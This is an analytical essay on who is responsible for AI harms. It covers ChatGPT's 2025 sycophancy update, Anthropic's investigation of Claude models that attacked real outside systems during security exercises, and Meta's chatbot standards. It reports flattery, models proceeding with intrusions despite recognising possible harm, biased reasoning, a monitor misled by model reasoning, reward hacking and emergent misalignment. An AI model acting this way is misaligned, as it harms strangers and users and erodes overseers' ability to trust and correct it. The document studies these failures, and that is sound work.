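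The best defence is that the failure came from a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong. The testers' doubts were vague, and a company that stopped every release that seemed slightly off to someone would release very little. OpenAI also says that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice. Even the missing sycophancy test might not have helped, because in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of this kind.

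That last point would be a good defence for a subtle failure, but the April flattery was so blatant that users complained right away. Testing the model on a few hundred prompts describing bad plans would very probably have exposed it. OpenAI's specification prohibited sycophancy, but the company had no way of checking whether a new model complied. That looks like a lack of reasonable care. If managers also knew that their specialists were discussing sycophancy by name, they were reckless in the moral sense.

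This would not be enough to prove negligence in court. Most users who were told their cafe had potential suffered no injury that negligence law recognises, and anyone who did would have to show that a version of ChatGPT available for only a few days caused it.

### Flattery after the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly conceded that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

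This decision is harder to defend than the launch because OpenAI could no longer claim it didn't know about the problem. It could argue that an older version would have had other faults and that a proper repair takes months. Those reasons might justify restoring the March version for a while, but OpenAI should then also have prominently warned users who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how much flattery contributed, and most people in a crisis have more than one problem.

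GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, flattered users much less, by OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists reducing sycophancy among the model's advances, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the figures. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying ones.

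Later tests by outsiders are less reassuring. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. They also used 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side, to see whether a model would tell both people they were not at fault. They ran every test through both the consumer website and the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. The percentages combine four kinds of sycophancy.

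| Model | Consumer website | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These percentages don't contradict OpenAI's figures, because the researchers counted milder behaviour, such as softening a criticism or acknowledging the user's feelings, which is sometimes only polite. Klem and Peters also cite an earlier study in which the average intensity of ChatGPT's overt praise fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. Overt praise has become rarer, but milder ways of taking the user's side remain common.

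The gap between the columns matters to anyone checking a fix, because most studies test models through the programming interface, which would understate the sycophancy the public gets from three of these four chatbots. Memory also needs checking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. In 2025, OpenAI had suspected that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

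### Who has to put it right

Even if the defence is correct and OpenAI was blameless in April, someone still had to deal with a chatbot that was celebrating hunger. In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), Mark Bovens distinguishes "passive" responsibility, which is answering for what has already happened, from "active" responsibility, which starts from the question of what needs doing now.

The political philosopher David Miller offers a way to decide who must do it. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he calls a duty to help people in trouble "remedial responsibility" and lists several connections that can create it. A person may be to blame for the trouble, have caused it innocently, have benefited from it, or be best able to end it. No connection always takes priority, so when they point to different people, we have to weigh them.

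Only OpenAI had the ability to repair the problem at its source, by retraining GPT-4o or withdrawing it. Users could instruct the model to give blunter answers, but the people who most needed them were the least likely to ask. Ability alone can't determine who has a duty to make the repair, though, because that would give the most work to whoever is most competent. A rival laboratory doesn't acquire a duty to fix ChatGPT just because it has excellent sycophancy tests.

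Flattery brings people back to a chatbot, and OpenAI's business depends on repeat use. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When a company profits from an agreeable product, fairness gives it a reason to bear the burden if the product is too agreeable, but the company is also under pressure to stop correcting it early.

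Millions of users contributed to the flattery by pressing the thumbs-up button, and they did nothing wrong. Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that people whose ordinary, blameless actions help to produce an injustice share a responsibility to change the process. ChatGPT's users could do little more than complain, which they did. OpenAI was much closer to the cause, because it decided how a thumbs-up would affect the model.

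In this case, all these connections lead to OpenAI. If another company had built a counselling app on GPT-4o, they would be split between the two companies. The other company would profit from the app and talk to the patients, but it couldn't retrain the model. It would owe its patients a warning and perhaps a switch to a different model, while OpenAI would still be responsible for repairing GPT-4o.

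A developer can have these duties even if it did nothing wrong, though that may seem unfair. Suppose a car's handbrake fails without warning, and the car rolls backwards and pins a cyclist against a wall. The owner had the car serviced last week and is not to blame. She still has to move it before anyone works out whose fault it was, because it is her car and she has the keys. It would also be wrong for her to drive away without a word to the cyclist.

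Several philosophers have tried to explain that last judgement. In "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels. Susan Wolf, who excused JoJo, argued in "The Moral of Moral Luck" (2001) that taking responsibility for the consequences of what one does is an unnamed virtue, even when those consequences are partly due to bad luck. David Enoch goes further in "Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency" (2012), arguing that taking responsibility can be morally required. On this view, the driver would be at fault if he treated the death as no concern of his, even though he isn't to blame for causing it.

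Taking responsibility includes actions such as explaining and compensating, which a company can do even if it can't have the feeling Bernard Williams described. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that people who develop and use AI owe reasons to those affected by its decisions. They would owe these reasons even if nobody needed them to assign blame.

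OpenAI met some of these duties promptly. It withdrew the update, published two fairly frank explanations and promised to let behavioural problems block future launches. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described how work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI did less to find people whom ChatGPT had already harmed. At the time of the update, it was not searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had no list of people to contact.

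### When a repair could look like a confession

A company that expects every repair to count against it in court has a reason to leave the flaw alone. American rules of evidence address this problem. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, bars an injured person from using later safety measures to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. California's Evidence Code 1151, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, bars their use only to prove negligence or culpable conduct.

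In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the Supreme Court of California explained the purpose and limits of its rule against using later improvements as evidence of carelessness. A passenger was seriously injured when a vehicle fell 500 feet into a canyon. He blamed its aluminium gear box, and three years after the accident the manufacturer switched to iron. The court let the jury hear about the switch because he was also suing under strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. The judges thought a mass producer was unlikely to keep selling a dangerous product, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

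Justice Clark dissented, pointing out that people often make repairs because it is decent or because they have learned something new, and that a jury may mistake the repair for an admission of fault. The same reasoning separates forward-looking responsibility from blame, since the driver who moves her car off the cyclist isn't admitting fault by doing so.

A hypothetical user, Ana, illustrates how the rules might apply to the April update. She follows ChatGPT's advice on Saturday, April 26, and injures herself. If she sues for negligence, neither rule lets her use Monday's rollback to prove it. If she instead claims that ChatGPT is a defective product, a California court could admit the rollback under *Ault*, provided it accepts that a chatbot is a product. In federal court, Rule 407 would still exclude the rollback as proof of a defect, but she could introduce it for another purpose, such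 as showing that a less flattering version was feasible if OpenAI disputed this.

In June, Ben follows similar advice from the restored version. The rollback happened before his injury, and the official note on a 1997 amendment, in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), confirms that Rule 407 doesn't cover measures taken before the injury. Ben could therefore use the rollback to show that OpenAI already knew about the danger. The rule gives a developer some protection for repairing a flaw, but a partial repair can count against the developer if someone else is hurt later.

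It is less clear whether the rules cover OpenAI's explanations. Rule 407 excludes "measures" without defining the word, and judges have disagreed about what it covers. Withdrawing a model is plainly a measure, but writing that the launch was "the wrong call" is more like a statement about the past, and a court might well let a jury read it. Neither rule protects the testers' warnings, because they came before the launch. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to fix the flaw and say as little as possible, even though Coeckelbergh thinks the company owes the people affected an explanation.

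### Could ChatGPT owe a correction?

If a user objects that starving is nothing to celebrate, ChatGPT can withdraw its affirmations and suggest a doctor. But it can't change the training that produced them or find the other people who received something similar. If a duty requires the power to carry it out, ChatGPT could at most have a duty to correct what it told that user.

The chatbot owes even that only if it can treat the user's objection as a reason. Coeckelbergh assumes that AI systems lack the freedom and awareness needed for responsibility, and concludes that they are neither responsible nor irresponsible. Someone who accepts the functionalist arguments about Tesber might allow that a chatbot has something like aims. But having an obligation also involves recognising that someone else has a claim on you.

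It is also unclear who would owe amends. A person who reforms is still there to apologise for the wrong they did. OpenAI switched off the April model instead of reforming it, and replaced it with an earlier one that had never written the lines about hunger.

A future system might be able to retrain itself, but its corrections would depend on its idea of a good correction. A system that had learned from approval would probably favour corrections that users liked. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend.

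## Claude models that attacked real systems: testing a plea of ignorance

In April 2025, ChatGPT described a user's hunger accurately and then praised it. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 seemed to make the opposite mistake, judging an act correctly but getting the facts wrong. During a security test, it wrote in its reasoning that an attack on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then attacked the real internet after writing that it was a simulation.

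If the model was simply wrong about that, it made a factual misclassification, and its moral standard needs no correction. Ignorance of the facts is the least controversial excuse, but it is a good excuse only when it explains the act. Suppose Travis, the taxi driver who cares only about profit, had not seen the man lying in the lane. "I didn't see him" would be a weak excuse, because Travis would have driven on anyway.

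We can only guess what a person would have done if they had known the facts. Anthropic could come closer to finding out what a model would have done, because a developer can return the model to an earlier point, correct what it has read and let it choose again.

### Four intrusions

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Anthropic's partner Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access and did not state which systems were off limits. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that stop its released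 models from hacking.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security companies that scan new packages, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database. In four runs, Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. In the worst run, it copied users' data and deleted an account.

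An internal research model lost contact with its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped once it recognised that the company was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the exercise, but the command did not work. During the run, it entered an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information.

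Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents, or tried to hide what it had done.

### Why Anthropic first blamed the test

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, before it had found the Opus 4.6 incident. In it, Anthropic called the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The models had written that they were in a simulation, which Anthropic thought was arguably a reasonable belief.

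This reading has some merit, because Anthropic had told the models something false about where they were. If a film director tells a stuntman that a shop window is made of sugar, and it turns out to be a real one, people will mostly blame the director.

But the July report also contained details that didn't fit a plea of ignorance. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 spent hundreds of steps trying to obtain an email address, a phone number and money, which a security exercise would hardly require. It also took the 2026 date on the outside systems as proof that they were fake, although the date was correct.

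Anthropic withdrew its first reading in September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. One of the company's monitors, a language model that checks transcripts for sabotage and recklessness, was vulnerable to the same mistake. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could also read the model's reasoning, but about half when the researchers removed that reasoning.

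Anthropic now thinks the incidents show two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is already doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could harm someone.

### Rewinding Mythos 5

The main test of the ignorance plea is a method called resampling:

1. The researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, such as just before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package.
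2. They edit what the model has just read, for example by adding technical details that point to a real system or to a fake one.
3. They run the model many times from that point, while another model invents the responses of the outside computers.
4. They count how often it still attacks.

If the false belief explains the attack, evidence that the target is real should make attacks rarer. When Mythos 5 was about to act, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with such evidence, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it had read. In one run it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless" after noting that this looked like the real thing or a very complete simulation.

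Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. This conclusion may be premature, because the added evidence hardly changed what the model said about harm. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of runs with the added evidence and 10% without, a difference well within the margin of error. If the evidence didn't correct the model's belief, the experiment can't show what the model would do without that belief.

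In a further experiment, the researchers did correct it by adding a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet, not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. So this version of the test supports the plea of ignorance fairly well.

Even so, the model often went ahead while writing that its target might be real. This is reckless in the moral sense, like the father who notices that the chocolate bar is already open. In one follow-up conversation, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researcher asked why it was proceeding, then, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% instead of stopping. In similar conversations, it withdrew its admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

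A 5% chance of breaking into a stranger's company is a good reason to stop and check. Treating that risk as trivial would be a moral misclassification even if the estimate were honest.

### Whether the mistake was honest

When the researchers showed copies of Mythos 5 each response from the outside computers on its own, the copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, in about 1% of its steps.

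The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That figure soon fell to about 15% and was close to zero by the time the model published the package.

If the early answers are accurate, even Gideon Rosen might blame Mythos 5, because its later ignorance would stem from a wrong decision that it made while aware that it might be harming someone. However, the answers come from copies that a researcher had just asked about harm, and the question may have raised a possibility that the model had not considered during the run. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with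 13% otherwise).

Anthropic tried to address this problem with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 steps whose reasoning mentioned a simulation, the translation indicated that the environment was real. But these tools sometimes produce fabricated content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down.

Another experiment suggests a defence other than ignorance. The researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

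If Mythos 5 kept attacking mainly because it had already been attacking, the momentum might have bypassed its judgement, as Talbert thinks a compulsion does. But Mythos 5 might instead have been like a burglar who finds it hard to leave halfway through a burglary, which is not a compulsion. The experiment can't show which comparison fits better.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 could not plead that it thought its target was a simulation. When asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the company's systems, reasoning that they were reachable from the exercise and had the right name. A demolition crew makes the same kind of mistake when it goes to Elm Street instead of Elm Road, knowing the house is real but wrongly believing that the owner has agreed to the demolition.

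In the replays, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real site about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was only reading. When the test's operator forbade access, the model left the site alone in every run.

So a mistake about permission does seem to explain what Opus 4.7 did, but the mistake was careless. The model's reasoning raised the question of authorisation in only 1.5% of the replays. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's systems, it conceded every time that nobody had. The people who set up the exercise were careless about the same point, since a web search would have shown that the fictional company's name resembled a real company's.

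### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured by the research model, the newest of the three it had studied and the only one that had stopped when it recognised a real company. The model had also put more effort than Mythos 5 into working out whether it was on the real internet. It reasoned for about 50,000 tokens, the length of a short book, and ran experiments before concluding that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet.

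In replays that started when the model saw the real company's name, however, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. When the researchers replaced the name with an invented one, it never backed off. When they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it always backed off. The model's false belief therefore affected its behavior, but it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

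Writing the start of the model's reasoning is an imprecise way to correct a belief, because a language model tends to continue in line with what it appears to have just written. Even a neutral opening raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%.

The research model was also biased towards continuing. Copies that saw its evidence piece by piece judged 66% of it to be a sign of the real internet, while the model had judged 31% that way in the original run. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted this bias when the researchers pointed it out.

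It behaved much better when the researchers changed the instructions so that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. When they replayed the run from the moment its target went offline, it gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had asked for such an exit and found it blocked. If these two models attacked strangers partly because they had no acceptable way to fail, much of the fault lies in the design of the exercise.

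### A harder test from the UK AI Security Institute

A separate incident in July 2026 involved Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it.

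Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the plea of ignorance harder than Anthropic had. In a long task, a model periodically replaces its older history with a summary and works from that. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With about four of them added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs.

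This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence stopped the model. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic's sentence was in the last thing the model had read, whereas AISI's corrections were in a summary followed by up to 50 more turns. The momentum effect would make those earlier corrections much weaker.

Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models the researchers tested, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. For some of these models, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only with certain wordings of the question.

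When a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned harm to real people in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the other attack runs, the model had the knowledge but apparently did not use it. That might be an innocent lapse, like that of a parent who forgets a child in a hot car. But Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite the words "DO NOT ATTACK", whereas a note on the dashboard would be enough to remind almost any parent.

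### How often the behaviour returns

Four incidents are too few to show how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic built simulated exercises with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time.

The successors did much better than Mythos 5, but not better than every older model. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than a stage in a steady improvement.

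Anthropic warns against taking the exact percentages seriously. The program that ran the exercises was meant to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a model meets an impossible task like this in ordinary use. Also, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had written, correctly, that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake.

Mythos 5 had written the same thing on the real internet, which counts against concluding that the models are harmless whenever they think something is at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model has recognised a simulation. Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in their replays, but they suspect this was partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

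### Training that rewarded cheating

The models' tendency to carry on regardless of the consequences presumably came from their training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks that developers call "environments". A flawed environment rewards cheating or can be completed only by cheating.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reports that in April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automatic warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

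Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments to see what effect they could have. All were real environments where a model had cheated during an actual training run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons when it thought a grader wanted this.

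In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic simulated parts of that attack, and a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, ever did. The experiment shows that flawed rewards can produce a model that attacks outsiders, but not that they produced Mythos 5, whose training was far more varied.

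### Evidence against a simple cause

Anthropic looked through its training records and found no single root cause. If the rewards had taught Mythos 5 to reason in a biased way, biased reasoning should have become more common during training. Instead, the share of training episodes with mild forms of it fell from 3.4% to 2.0%.

Some episodes resembled the incident more closely. In tasks with mock websites, Mythos 5 sometimes did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by writing that the site was not real. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. This behaviour also fell during training, from 0.65% to 0.14% of episodes in those tasks. Opus 5 finished its training at a higher rate, 0.21%, but behaved much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercises, so the frequency of such episodes is a poor guide to what a model will do later.

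The websites in these tasks really were fake. Anthropic suggests that models may learn from such training to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. That habit would concern facts, and more varied training might correct it. But the colleague's card also involves a moral judgement that dishonest or destructive acts are acceptable as long as the setting is fake. A model that has learned that judgement becomes dangerous when it is wrong about the setting.

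The most awkward fact for Anthropic is that it released a version of Mythos 5 trained without a few environments it had designed to reward a model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It had also trained a version with them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more pleasant to use. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the environments out was a mistake.

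A later comparison supports this. Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point, adding more of these environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. The added set of environments was broader than the one Anthropic had originally left out, so the original set might have helped less.

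### What Anthropic could have known

Researchers knew well before 2026 that training a model on one narrow behaviour can change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. When the examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class on computer security, the effect disappeared. So the effect depends heavily on whether training presents the behaviour as permitted.

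In Anthropic's own study of November 2025, a model learned to cheat in programming environments used in Anthropic's real training, then went on to commit sabotage and cooperate with malicious people. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model wrote a weakened version of a tool for detecting misalignment. Standard safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but not when it was programming.

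Mythos 5 similarly gave the right answer about harm when asked but attacked while carrying out tasks. AISI's researchers think its alignment training may have carried over better to questions than to long, difficult tasks. Anthropic had seen this kind of failure about two months before the earliest of the four incidents took place in January 2026.

Anthropic had more specific warnings as well. In February 2026 it threw away three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after noticing reward hacking. The model had also searched for users' credentials without permission, according to its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's further admission that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared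 only after employees had begun to use it, and that long runs on a network were hard to test quickly beforehand.

No one at Anthropic had predicted the exact circumstances. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. But it had good reason to expect that a model under pressure to complete a long task might ignore a boundary.

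### How careless was it?

The evidence that Anthropic was careless in training is mixed. An indifferent company would not have stopped changes for a month to repair its training environments, and nobody has shown that the flawed environments caused the attacks. Letting production get ahead of the checks was worse, because Anthropic's own research had by then shown what cheating in training could lead to. Anthropic also released the version of Mythos 5 that users would prefer. This was a lesser form of OpenAI's mistake with ChatGPT, although Anthropic had a weaker warning because the test results could have been due to chance.

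The case against Anthropic is much clearer for the tests themselves. Anthropic switched off a model's safeguards, told it to hack, and relied on a single barrier without making sure it was there. The danger was foreseeable without research on emergent misalignment. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly sealed, so the link between the error and the harm is not in doubt. Irregular shares the blame, but that does not reduce Anthropic's.

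The false statement about internet access gives the models some excuse for their first steps outside the exercise. It is a much weaker excuse for what Mythos 5 did more than a thousand steps later, after it had encountered hundreds of signs that the statement was wrong.

Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is an example of forward-looking responsibility. It informed the organisations it had harmed and now runs a monitor that can halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction cannot turn out to be false if a model finds that it has access.

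Most of the evidence about Anthropic's conduct comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the investigation's outcome. It therefore agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. No findings from METR's investigation had appeared by early December 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a separate assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

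## Meta's chatbot rules: when the written standard itself approves the harm

Anthropic searched its training records but found no single cause of Mythos 5's recklessness. At Meta, the mistaken moral judgement was much easier to find because people had written it into the chatbot rules.

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published two articles by Jeff Horwitz about an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both articles, which helped win a Pulitzer Prize. The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

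These standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They included sample lines, one of which complimented an eight-year-old's body, but they prohibited chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race. A chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could not use openly dehumanising language, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). A chatbot could also tell someone that the usual treatment for advanced colon cancer involves healing crystals. The standards described this as obviously incorrect but allowed it because no Meta policy required information to be accurate.

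In each example, the people who wrote the rules knew the relevant facts (the child was eight, the paragraph was demeaning, the medical claim was false) and still classified the output as acceptable. They added that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so they may have thought that flirting with a child was bad, but not bad enough to forbid. That is still a moral misclassification, and people made it before any model produced any output.

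### Meta's reply and its repairs

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He said other Meta policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but conceded that the company had enforced them inconsistently.

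If those other policies existed, the passages are harder to excuse, because the approvers didn't have to work out a better standard themselves. Their company already had one. The passages are also hard to see as a drafting mistake, because somebody had considered how far a chatbot's compliments to a child could go and had drawn a line at a particular age.

Meta deleted the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them in early August. It left other passages in place, including those that allowed false information and romantic roleplay with adults.

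Deleting a sentence from the guidelines doesn't change a model that developers have already trained. At the end of August, Meta announced that it was also changing the training so that its chatbots would no longer discuss romance, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers. The Decoder reports that a second spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines were inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes".

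Two senators asked Meta how the passages got into the standards. Hawley (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the day after the articles appeared and announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired. He asked for every draft of the standards and for records showing who had decided to change them, when and why. Markey (2025) asked how Meta had produced and approved the document, and whether the employees who test its chatbots by trying to provoke bad behaviour used it. The testers' use of the document matters because a tester who applies a mistaken standard will pass a model that has learned the same mistake.

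Markey had urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, so the company could hardly claim it had not been warned.

### What the courts have established

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, and the case later expanded to include Meta's chatbots. Internal documents from the case became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that, according to these documents, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents.

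In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times, and set penalties of $375 million. The verdict concerned what Meta had told young people about the risks of its platforms, not the chatbot rules. The judge then decided a separate claim in New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), dated August 6. He found that Meta's platforms had helped create a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health and safety, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards repairing it.

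The judge also held that harmful use of the chatbots was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". Meta had argued at length that teenagers evade its safety tools, yet it expressed what he called "exasperated surprise" that people didn't use its chatbots as instructed. He ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. The requirement to prevent them is important because, by Stone's account, Meta had already prohibited them.

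These findings describe the problem as misuse, which makes Meta look less responsible than its own document does. Under the Content Risk Standards, a child could receive a flirtatious reply without misusing the chatbot, because the rules allowed such replies.

The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new safeguards, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. A larger case may end in a settlement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced a proposed agreement with a coalition of 51 attorneys general, subject to court approval. The announced terms include time limits and notifications but do not mention chatbots.

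The courts have found that harm from the chatbots was foreseeable. These proceedings have not settled who wrote the passages, whether every approver read them, or whether any particular child received a romantic message because of them.

### Permission and orders

The benefits assistant learned its error from old case files, and the April version of ChatGPT learned from rewards to flatter users. Neither failure required anyone to believe that the harm was acceptable. A developer can say that nobody noticed the pattern in bad data, or that nobody expected the model to exploit a bad reward. Someone who has written "it is acceptable" above an example of the harm can't use either defence.

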